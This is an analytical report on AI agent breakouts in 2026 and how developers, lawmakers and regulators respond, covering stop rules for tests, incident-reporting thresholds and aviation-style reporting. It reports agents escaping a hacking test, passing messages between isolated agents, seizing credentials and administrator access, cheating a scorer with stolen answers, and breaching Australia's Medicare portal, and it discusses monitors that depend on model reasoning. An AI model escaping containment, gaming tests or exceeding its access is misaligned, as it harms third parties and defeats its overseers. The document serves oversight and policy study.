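OpenAI grouped its corrective actions into security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The technical report lists most of these actions under "Changes made", but many were still plans in August, described with phrases such as "is developing" and "will identify".

Later OpenAI posts and press reports show some progress. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September with six new cases, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported a new internal process for raising safety issues. OpenAI then published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. Its *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, in an entry dated 9 November.

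The fullest update is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) report details from it.

| Heading | Announced in August | Latest evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | Stronger sandboxes, two separate layers of network control, regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences | Training runs offline, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet |
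| Monitoring | Automated checks of agents' written reasoning and actions wherever they use tools, with round-the-clock alerts | Covers all internal uses involving tools |
| Alignment | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely; training to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents | Initial guidelines call for safety documentation before frontier training continues; OpenAI was still writing the full framework in late September |
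| Incident response | Clear triggers for escalation, named decision-makers, a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm | Control Room announced; research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order |

All of this is OpenAI's own account of its progress. The containment and shutdown measures seem furthest along. It is harder to tell whether the changes to training have worked, because that would require testing whether newer models cheat less when a task is impossible.

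OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the investigators had improved their monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour by studying the incident, and the company doesn't say how often the system raises false alarms. Even when the June alert reached people, they let the run continue.

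The monitoring also depends on what a model writes as it reasons. Nolan reports that OpenAI found its new Astra model's reasoning substantially less revealing about possible misbehaviour. The monitoring also requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company under pressure to save money could easily come to see that as waste after a quiet year.

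### Which signals should stop a test

Under its 30-minute rule, OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the run continued without any recorded reason.

The rule still leaves room for the June mistake. The responders knew that the alert was real and where it came from, but someone could call it a false alarm because a hacking test was expected to produce scans. An escalation rule therefore has to name the signals that stop a test before the test begins, whether or not anyone can explain them. A rule for the 27 June alert might look like this:

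1. Stop the test if an agent contacts another agent it should be isolated from, uses access it wasn't given, or reaches any system outside its assigned target. One of these is enough.
2. The person on call can stop the test without asking permission. If nobody answers the alert within 30 minutes, it stops automatically.
3. Stop every other run that uses the same model or shared service, including training, and preserve the records.
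4. Only a named senior person outside the team running the test can let it continue, and that person must write down why.
5. Before a restart, somebody must explain how the agents crossed the boundary, search earlier records for the same behaviour, and check whether training rewarded it.

Under this rule, the message board alone would have been enough to stop the run on 27 June. The search of earlier records might have found the team that had seen the same thing in May. On 5 July OpenAI followed the first half of such a rule by stopping and fixing the service, but it restarted without the checks in the last step.

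Pausing is costly, but it can be worthwhile even when a breach is unlikely. Suppose a day's pause costs $200,000, a breach would cost $20 million, and the pause would prevent it. Pausing is then worth the cost whenever the chance of a breach is above 1%. Responders who pause only when a breach seems likely are using far too high a threshold.

Too many needless stops would undermine the rule, because people would start approving exceptions by habit, as NASA did when it waived its launch restriction for flight after flight. The signals should therefore depend on whether an agent crosses a boundary, not on whether its behaviour looks hostile. Even an aggressive attack on the assigned target is part of the test, but a message to another agent should stop the run, even if it is polite. The company should also count how often people override the rule. If they do so most of the time, it needs to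 change the signals or find out why staff no longer take them seriously.

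## Deciding which events must be reported

A rule for stopping a test protects the company running it. Other developers and governments learn about an event during the test only if somebody tells them. A reporting threshold is the criterion, set by law or agreement, for whether the company must report the event.

As of December 2026, the legally binding reporting thresholds are high. Three US states share one definition, and no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met it, as Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Definitions that would cover most of the year's breakouts exist only in voluntary guidance and unfinished bills.

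### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or enormous damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same definition but set a shorter reporting deadline.

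The EU AI Act requires two groups of companies to report "serious incidents". Article 55 covers companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in critical infrastructure.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Deadline | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
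| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
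| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by each member state | In force on paper; most of the rules it depends on start in December 2027 |

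In all three states, a developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine if they don't.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July. That law's requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits take effect later than its other provisions, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

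The EU postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). ComplexDiscovery reported shortly beforehand that the AI Office's enforcement role would still start on 2 August 2026.

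*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, which sets out the duty to report, has a start date of 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 comes later in the Act, so the postponement does not appear to cover it. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The duty to report is therefore probably in force but applicable to almost nobody until December 2027.

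### The Hugging Face breach under state law

OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test in July 2026 and took over servers at another company. The four parts of the definition of "critical safety incident" apply to that breach as follows.

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training sets, or theft or alteration of them, if this leads to death or injury. The agents took code and credentials, and nobody was hurt. Under this part, even the theft of OpenAI's best model wouldn't count unless it injured someone.
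2. Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The breach did involve conduct on the law's list, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The damage was nowhere near large enough.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents for days, but they injured nobody.
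4. A model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. No harm is necessary, so this is the only part that the breach might meet.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), by the lawyers Arnold and Llerena, examined the fourth part soon after OpenAI's announcement. They concluded that the agents had arguably been deceptive in trying to pass a test with stolen answers, but might simply have been using every means available. METR's later finding about the agents' motive strengthens the case for deception, because studying how the scorer worked looks like preparation for passing off a cheated answer. It's still debatable whether a scorer is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

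The breach probably meets the condition about tests, because OpenAI had designed the exercise to draw out hacking against an assigned target, and nobody had planned an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to satisfy, because a breach with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. Agents that go from one foothold to administrator-level access in under 13 hours are clearly capable of doing more damage, which is some reason to think the condition was met. But the law doesn't specify how much more dangerous a model must look before the risk has "materially increased".

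California officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Their reading fits the threshold's wording, but that wording is a problem because a developer can't know whether it has to report an event until it has determined whether its model was deceptive and what the event implies about the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to produce that sort of information.

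A report under SB 53 would have added little in any case. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, the day after responders found the stolen credentials. California's deadline would have come about two weeks later. The report would have been confidential, and the law requires little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Reports about the warnings in May and June would have been much more useful, but those events were even further below the reporting threshold.

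California may not fix this soon. By January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

### The breach under EU law

In the EU, an event is a "serious incident" if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues observe that this definition mainly covers harm that has happened and leaves out near-misses.

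Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and a platform for sharing AI models isn't critical infrastructure in the usual sense. The incident could count as a breach of fundamental rights if the agents exposed personal data, because EU law protects a fundamental right to data protection. Harm to property is the closest fit, since the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, but the definition doesn't specify how much harm is serious.

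Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition arguably doesn't cover the breach. They add that the European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

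Fischer and Presta call the Office's action an investigation, as does Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, described it more narrowly, as requests about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Such requests don't mean the Office has concluded that either company broke the law, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events. But the Office could question both companies during that dispute, whereas SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power.

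The definition may also fit groups of agents poorly. The European Commission invited comments on its draft guidance for Article 73 in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) objected in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system fails once and causes one harm. They cite the GTG-1002 spying campaign, whose operators split an attack into tasks that each looked innocent to Claude, so no single event was clearly reportable. The roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board before the Hugging Face breach would raise the same difficulty.

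### Federal demands and voluntary practices

As Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), no US federal law specifically requires an AI developer to report dangerous behaviour, but some general laws apply to particular consequences. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal information. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to tell the public if there was no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm.

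Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is one attempt to fill this gap. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill of this kind that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

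Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) describes a reporting programme that a House subcommittee put into its draft of the annual defence bill in May 2026. The proposed programme would cover only the Department of Defense and its contractors, but a much broader range of events than the state laws. It would apply when an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, operates outside approved guardrails, or performs materially worse. It would also cover weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

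The White House task force went further in October and demanded immediate disclosure after the visa applications. According to Hoefer, the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing an incident-reporting process. The demand has political weight, particularly with companies that had just signed the voluntary White House Accord, but it isn't a law with a deadline and a fine.

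The guidance that followed, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is also voluntary, but its definitions suit agents far better than the binding ones do. Hoefer reports that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. If the primary cause is an action that an attacker directed, such as when a hacker tricks a model into misbehaving, it is a different type of event.

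The guidance defines a near-miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It sets up channels for reporting both near-misses and control incidents to the three agencies. Under these definitions, the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would both count. The events of late June, when OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal service, very probably would too.

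Voluntary guidance could gain some legal force through a clause in the state laws. Each state may designate a federal document as an alternative to its own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the federal standards and then fails to meet them violates state law. But developers have little reason to choose standards that impose a broader reporting duty.

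### Where to draw the line

The advantage of a threshold based on harm done is that outsiders can check it, since a company can't easily argue about whether somebody died. But governments and the public will hear about severe harm even without a report. Arnold and Llerena make this point about the state laws, and argue that loss of control and model theft should be reportable even when they cause no harm.

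Potential harm is a better guide than actual harm to what people can learn from an event, and using it to decide what must be reported would bring in near-misses. But somebody has to imagine what could have happened. A cautious employee can see a possible disaster in almost any mistake, while a tired employee on call can convince himself that a serious mistake wasn't dangerous. "Could lead to harm" can also be interpreted very broadly, as in the OECD's category of hazards, which can include a forecast of job losses.

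Arnold and Llerena propose a third approach, which is to require reports of whatever would most change how governments and the public understand risk, including anything unexpected. This suits near-misses because a harmless escape is much more informative when the developer had thought escapes were very rare. Familiar events could also drop off the list once people understood them.

But surprise depends on what the people who saw the event expected, and people at a company who have come to treat a warning as normal are no longer surprised by it. For example, OpenAI's responders in June probably weren't surprised that a hacking test produced scans. A rule based on surprise would work better if developers wrote down before a test what they expected the agents to do and which limits they expected to hold.

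The fourth approach is a fixed list of events. A list for agents might include using access that nobody granted, reaching a system outside the assignment, destroying live data without permission, and copying model weights out of the company. Staff could apply it quickly because they would not have to judge whether an event involved intent, deception or catastrophe. The table applies all four approaches to events from the past year.

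| Event | Harm done | Potential harm | Surprise | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | Yes, though Railway recovered the data | Yes | Probably not, after the Replit case | Yes |
| OpenAI's June alert | No | Yes, though responders let the test continue | Probably not, since responders expected scans | Yes |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Some, but probably too little for the state laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
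| Visa applications, disclosed October 2026 | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

The list catches all four events, partly because its author already knew about them. A list written in 2024 might have missed agents passing notes to one another, so a regulator needs the authority to update the list, and developers need a catch-all category for events that surprise them. With those two additions, a list looks like the best trigger for a first notice. Actual or potential harm is more useful for deciding how detailed the later report should be.

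### Which companies and which models

GovAI's brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its strongest evidence is that the public learned of the recent breakouts from the developers, the companies their agents had breached, government testers and independent researchers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

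Internal testing matters because developers use their most capable models before anyone else does, sometimes with safeguards switched off to measure what the models can do. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. The binding laws address internal use. Incident reports under SB 53 must state whether internal use was involved, and large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. But an internal incident must be reported only if it meets the same high threshold as any other incident.

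The social scientists Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think the state laws also cover the wrong set of models. A threshold based on training computation is a poor measure of an agent's danger, which depends more on how independently it works, what tools it has and where it is used. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the escape from OpenAI's test.

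The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what users do with it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build agents from a model and those that deploy them. The PocketOS deletion, for example, involved products from Anthropic, Cursor and Railway, and a reporting duty that applied only to Anthropic would fall on the company furthest from the missing backups.

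Extending the duty this far would bring in many thousands of companies, including small ones with no safety staff. It would also do little about people who build worms on purpose, because they won't report themselves. Reports about open models would have to come mostly from victims and the services that host the agents. Members of the public can already report to California, and will be able to report to New York and Illinois from 2027, but only about critical safety incidents. Accepting voluntary reports of less serious incidents would be a cheap first step. Matias and Zhang's proposal for infrastructure that makes reporting less costly would help small companies most.

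### Objections to wider reporting

Wider reporting has real costs, and the companies that would bear them aren't the only ones with reason to object.

Cost and volume are the most immediate problem. Suppose a developer runs ten million agent sessions a month, and in one out of every 10,000 an agent tries something it isn't allowed to do. That makes 1,000 events a month. If a full report on each takes two hours, the developer needs about twelve people writing reports full-time, and a regulator needs people to read them. Most of the reports would describe a safeguard working as intended, and the few that mattered could easily be overlooked.

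A wide threshold doesn't require a full report on every event, which would be a bad rule. If monitors blocked 995 of those attempts and five reached an outside system, the developer could send five short notices and one monthly summary counting the rest by type. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar arrangement, in which a developer sends a simple notice first if rushing a full report would interfere with containing the incident, then a thorough report once the event is over or if officials ask. They also recommend periodic reports for much of what companies learn about unreleased models, so that staff don't have to rush an assessment before a launch.

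OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia supports asking for a short first notice. The company waited a month after discovering that an agent had got into the country's Medicare statistics portal before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

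Incident reports could also leak secrets. A good one explains which defence failed and how, which helps competitors and, until somebody fixes the flaw, attackers. The state laws therefore exempt the reports from public-records requests and limit the public output to anonymised summaries. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. This protects secrets but hinders learning, because a developer with the same weakness may have to wait a year for a summary too vague to act on. There are also so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from the account of a famous breach wouldn't disguise the company. Confidentiality is sensible for the details of an unfixed flaw, but a short warning to other developers shouldn't have to wait for the public summary.

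Hoefer points out that candid reports can also help plaintiffs and prosecutors. GovAI therefore wants governments to try safe harbours for companies that report early.

The most serious objection to reporting duties is that they could discourage companies from looking for problems. A company has a reason to run fewer tests if testing a model can create a legal problem and leaving it untested can't. Arnold and Llerena warn of this where a duty depends on a risk assessment for which no law sets a minimum standard. SB 53 partly shares this weakness, because a large developer that makes few assessments of its internal use has little to summarise. The law requires the developer to follow its published safety framework, but the developer writes that framework. Wiley Rein's lawyers similarly expect that defence contractors might hesitate to show the government unfinished models if they had to report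 every weakness.

The deadlines create a related problem. California's deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never looked for incidents would never trigger it. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false homicide tip only in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic had detected the tip, so it would not have counted under a deadline that runs from discovery. New York and Illinois partly address this by also counting from when a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. This makes it harder to postpone a conclusion, but neither rule requires developers to look for incidents.

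Companies may test less if they have to report what they find. The state laws fine them only for failing to report, not for the incident itself, but this helps only a little because publicity and lawsuits can still cost far more than $1 million. Minimum testing requirements would help more, because they remove the advantage of not looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, so that no company suffers for uncovering a problem. There is little direct evidence on how strongly reporting duties would affect AI testing, so lawmakers should start by requiring light reports and track whether the number of tests changes.

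Voluntary disclosure is uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic published far more about their breaches than any of the state laws would have required. Google, according to Fischer and Presta, waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because publishing a long account draws questions that a quieter competitor avoids. A common minimum reporting requirement would reduce that disadvantage.

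### Signs of a badly set threshold

When a reporting threshold is too high, the regulator receives few reports even though newspapers cover many incidents. California's first summary will be a good test of its threshold. If the summary contains little or nothing from a year that included the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins, the state will have learned less from its reporting law than from the companies' blogs. A lack of reports could also mean that nothing serious happened, so the summary needs to be compared with publicly known events.

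When the reporting threshold is too low, reports pile up, many of them nearly identical, and officials rarely ask follow-up questions. The regulator can check for this by counting how many reports in a random sample contained information it didn't already have. If almost none did, those events belong in a periodic summary.

Vague wording in a reporting rule becomes apparent when two companies treat similar events differently, or when lawyers spend the first days of an incident arguing about a word such as "deceptive". It is harder to spot from the number of reports. The disagreement over whether EU law covered the Hugging Face breach is a sign of vague wording. A regulator could check for it before the next incident by giving several developers the same invented cases and asking which ones they would report.

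The effect on testing may be the slowest to appear. If developers run fewer risky tests after a law takes effect, or if outsiders are the first to find a growing share of incidents, the reporting duty may be discouraging companies from looking for problems. A fall in reports would then be a bad sign, even though it would look like an improvement in safety.

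## Getting people and companies to report

A reporting threshold works only if people who know about an event report it. The first to know are often employees who fear blame, followed by a company that fears lawsuits and bad publicity. Since 1976, American aviation has partly addressed this problem with a program that offers people protection from punishment in exchange for information. Hospitals copied the idea but benefited much less from it.

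### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975, five months after the crash of TWA Flight 514, and handed it to NASA within a year. The FAA had recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA knows aviation but can't suspend anyone's licence. The FAA provides the money and the immunity.

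NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report.

1. Filing: anyone involved in aviation can file, online or by post. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, about 53% came from airline and air taxi pilots. Flight attendants sent 1,302 and air traffic controllers 266.
2. Screening: two analysts read each report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If several people describe the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record.
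3. Follow-up: an analyst may phone the reporter to clear something up. This is possible because the system is confidential rather than anonymous, so NASA briefly knows who the reporter is.
4. Removing names: the top strip of the form holds the reporter's name, address and a time stamp. NASA sends it back to the reporter, removes all other identifying details and destroys the original report.
5. Alerts: if a report describes a hazard, staff send a version without names to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA. Urgent warnings go out as alert bulletins and the rest as "for your information" notices. Staff also discuss some of them in a monthly call with the FAA. NASA can't order anyone to act.
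6. Publication: selected records go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints extracts.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof of having filed. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the case meets four conditions: the violation was inadvertent; it involved no crime, accident or sign that the pilot was unqualified; the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.

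Filing a report doesn't protect pilots after an accident, so this arrangement mainly encourages them to report near-misses. A pilot who descends too early without hitting anything has a strong reason to file.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System says it received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally gets more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Many alerts concern small things. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move an X on a stretch of pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway.

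NASA also credits the system with helping to shape larger changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments. But it accepts that nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. The evidence for the system is therefore people's willingness to use it and the hazards fixed afterwards, which is decent evidence but doesn't include a measured fall in crashes.

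### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

Safety specialists call the principle behind this bargain "just culture". People can admit an honest mistake without being punished, but recklessness isn't protected. The psychologist James Reason, who did much to popularise the idea in the 1990s, recommended a substitution test: would somebody else with the same training probably have done the same thing in the same situation? If so, punishing the individual achieves little, because the next person will probably do it too.

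David Marx, who helped bring the idea into hospitals, separates three kinds of behaviour. A slip calls for sympathy and a better-designed system. A shortcut whose danger the person no longer sees calls for coaching. Consciously ignoring a serious risk calls for discipline. Normalization of deviance mostly belongs in the second category, which is the one angry managers are most likely to mistake for recklessness.

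On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test could continue. If most of their colleagues would have given the same advice, they are not to blame under the substitution test, and the company should look at what it had taught people to expect from such alerts. The case would be different if someone had muted an alarm they knew was genuine to finish a run.

Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, objects that who draws the line matters more than where it falls. For example, a manager who set a tired engineer's schedule is badly placed to judge whether the engineer was reckless. The FAA's written conditions reduce this problem, and so does keeping the people who read the reports out of decisions about punishment.

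### What hospitals got from the same idea

Hospitals adopted incident reporting on a large scale in the early 2000s, with aviation as the model. Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines handle such reports, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had copied the collection of reports and treated a growing number of them as a success in itself. In his view, they put much less effort into choosing the few reports that deserved investigation or making sure that changes followed.

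Later evidence supports Macrae. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), a review of Medicare patients' records by the US health department's inspector general, found that staff often hadn't thought of the missed events as harm. The hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and even fewer led to improvements.

By comparison, a study cited by Wei and Heim estimates that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Bird strikes are easy to recognise, and nobody is blamed for them. Harm from medical care is harder to distinguish from the effects of illness, and reporting it may implicate the reporter or a colleague.

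Confidentiality alone can't explain why aviation does better, because England's national hospital reporting system didn't ask for staff names either. Several other conditions probably matter more. NASA has experts read every report, while many hospitals lack the staff to do so. It sends each alert to an organisation that can fix the problem. Aircraft and procedures are also fairly standard, so a confusing chart in one cockpit is confusing in all of them, whereas two hospital wards may differ in layout, staffing and equipment. Pilots also get something definite in return for filing, while a nurse may fill in a form at the end of a shift and never hear about it again.

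These explanations come from comparing two industries, not from an experiment. NASA's system also has the hospitals' problem to some degree. It assigns every report a broad category but fully analyses only some, and the great majority never lead to an alert.

The standardisation of AI agents is encouraging, since many customers run the same model. Staffing is less encouraging, because a new reporting channel for AI could easily repeat the hospitals' mistake. Software makes reports easy to collect, but it doesn't provide staff who have the authority to act on them.

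### Why AI staff and companies keep quiet

A pilot who files a safety report with NASA admits a personal mistake to someone outside the airline, while an engineer who reports that an AI agent escaped its sandbox is usually describing a failure of the employer's product. The engineer's main fear is therefore retaliation by the employer, and a regulator's promise not to punish doesn't stop the employer from firing them. An engineer who misconfigured the sandbox also fears blame for the mistake, as a pilot would.

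Companies have their own reasons not to report. A full account of a failure could lead to lawsuits, leak secrets and give rivals' sales staff something to quote. Listed companies also have to consider their share price. Companies may also worry about upsetting governments, which are their customers and hosts as well as their regulators. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) describes Australia as a key location for AI data centres, where the industry already faces local opposition.

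Companies may also fail to report incidents for the more innocent reason that they don't yet know what they have. By late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Most of these may be trivial, but someone has to read them to find out.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting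 its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job.

A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff share. An account of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and an outside evaluator's computers can be hacked too. But even if OpenAI is right about its policies, colleagues who can't tell which conversation broke them have reason to avoid all such conversations. The timing was also unfortunate, because about three weeks earlier OpenAI had announced a new internal process for raising safety issues.

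There is little evidence about the effect on other staff. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. They know the workplace well, but they are also parties to the dispute. A count of internal safety reports before and after October would be better evidence, especially if it separated criticism of management decisions from routine bug reports.

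Whoever is right, a developer can write down in advance which outside evaluators its staff may talk to and what they must leave out. It can also have someone outside the staff's chain of command decide whether a disclosure broke the rules, as Dekker argues.

### The Medicare portal

The record of OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is unusually complete because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts in November. The agent's harmless task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions.

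| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff there find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 92 |
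| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the UN General Assembly | 96 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 101 |

OpenAI spent almost two thirds of the 83 days before its email either unaware of the breach or still searching its records, and no promise of leniency would have shortened that period. It then chose to finish investigating before sending the email, which took the remaining four weeks.

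The extra time didn't make the email accurate. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The statement also named three other Australian bodies whose sites OpenAI's agents had used in the same period. OpenAI described those cases as less serious and said it had found no evidence that the agents saw anyone's medical records. OpenAI could have sent a short first notice a month earlier, and it would have been no less reliable than the email.

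The recipients also lost time. Staff checked the public inbox that OpenAI had written to only once a day, and the news took nine days to get from there to the prime minister's office. A company can report promptly only if the government has given it a contact who answers at night.

OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better, and apologised. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reports that Kwon accepted that the government should have heard sooner and promised to report incidents immediately. Albanese had complained that the company took too long, but after the apology he praised it for being constructive and open with the government, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for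 breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). This is a mild form of the aviation bargain, because OpenAI's candour improved its standing even though it came late.

### Google's three companies

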